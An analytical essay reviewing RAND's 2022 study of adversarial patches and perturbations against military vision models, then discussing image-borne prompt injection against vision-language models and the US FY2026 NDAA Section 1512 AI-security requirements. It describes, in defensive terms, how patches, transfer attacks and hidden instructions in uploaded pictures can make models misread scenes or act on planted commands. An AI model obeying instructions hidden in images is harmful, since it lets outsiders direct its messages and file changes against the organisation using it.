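Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined how an enemy might hide a valuable vehicle from military AI systems. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, they concluded that such attacks pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies.

They argue that an enemy who wants to change the pixels of a military sensor's images must first break into the network that carries them, and that anyone who can do that can do more damage in other ways. They conclude that a realistic attacker has to change the physical scene instead. This is hard to do against a distant camera, as Zhang and colleagues found when they fixed printed patches to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). The patches had reduced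 object detection to nearly zero in digital tests, but on the real Jeep they stopped working above roughly 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. A patch might need to be the size of a football field to fool an aircraft at its usual distance.

Video also gives the defender many chances to identify a vehicle. Even if a patch worked in 99% of frames, a model would identify the vehicle in one frame out of every hundred, or once every 3.3 seconds on average at 30 frames a second. Neighbouring frames tend to share their errors, so the correct identifications might all fall within a few seconds of a longer video, but that could still be enough to send a second camera. RAND's researchers also point out that an enemy usually has cheaper and more reliable tricks that don't depend on AI, such as hiding a truck under a roof, which works on every model and on people too.

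Their finding that attackers need a great deal of knowledge is less convincing. In their own test on small photographs, a model's accuracy fell from 73% to 8% when the attacker knew everything about it, and to 18% when the attacker had neither the model nor its training data, a difference of only 10 percentage points. Anyone can now download a capable image encoder, which weakens the researchers' point that building a substitute model takes data and effort.

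The larger change since 2022 is in how attackers gain access. RAND's argument holds for an image sent from a military satellite to an analyst over a protected network, but not for a picture from social media or an attachment that staff upload to a chatbot. In those cases, the attacker controls every pixel and does not need to break into the network, because the organisation itself brings the file in.

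Attackers can now pursue more goals, too. RAND studied attackers who want to hide an object, but an attacker can also get a vision-language model to follow an instruction in a picture or give a slanted summary. If the model can send messages or change files, a single picture may cause harm that hiding a vehicle from a detector could not.

The umbrella attack is easier to reconcile with RAND's results. It worked on commercial products in the open air, a real advance on the Jeep experiment, but mainly within 20 metres (about 66 feet), where RAND's patches also had an effect. Printed patterns are probably still hard to use against high-altitude surveillance but easy to use against small drones that fly close to people.

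RAND mainly recommended combining sensors, such as cameras and radar, and running models at several image scales. This remains good advice for an organisation's own sensors, and for commercial satellite images when a second satellite can photograph the same place. It is little help with a video from a stranger's phone, because there is usually no other recording of the event. RAND also recommended having a team that can respond quickly. In a simulated radar test, reflectors placed on vehicles lowered a model's average precision from 57% to 32%, and retraining brought it back to 56%. Somebody has to notice the attack before the model can be retrained to counter it, which is another reason to keep the original files.

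### What US law now requires

The US Congress has since required the Department of Defense to adopt a policy on the cybersecurity of its AI systems. Section 1512 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, gave the department 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to do so. According to the archive copy in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the policy must cover security throughout a system's life, industry frameworks, testing and monitoring, and staff training.

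The section also required the department to review its practices and report to the Armed Services committees of both houses by 31 August 2026. The report has to identify gaps in protection, assess the use of unauthorised AI software and recommend improvements. The department does not have to publish the report, so the lack of a public copy would not show that it had missed the deadline.

The law lists threats that the policy must address, including prompt injection, model tampering, jailbreaks and supply chain attacks. Hidden instructions in images clearly fall under prompt injection, but the list does not name perturbations that make a model misread a picture, for example by describing a tank as an ambulance. The list is open-ended, so the department can add them, but a policy that covered only the named threats could satisfy the law without any test for them. The report must also analyse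 commercial tools that could protect the department's AI systems while they run, which would include filters for incoming images. The section sets no detection rate or false-positive rate for these tools.
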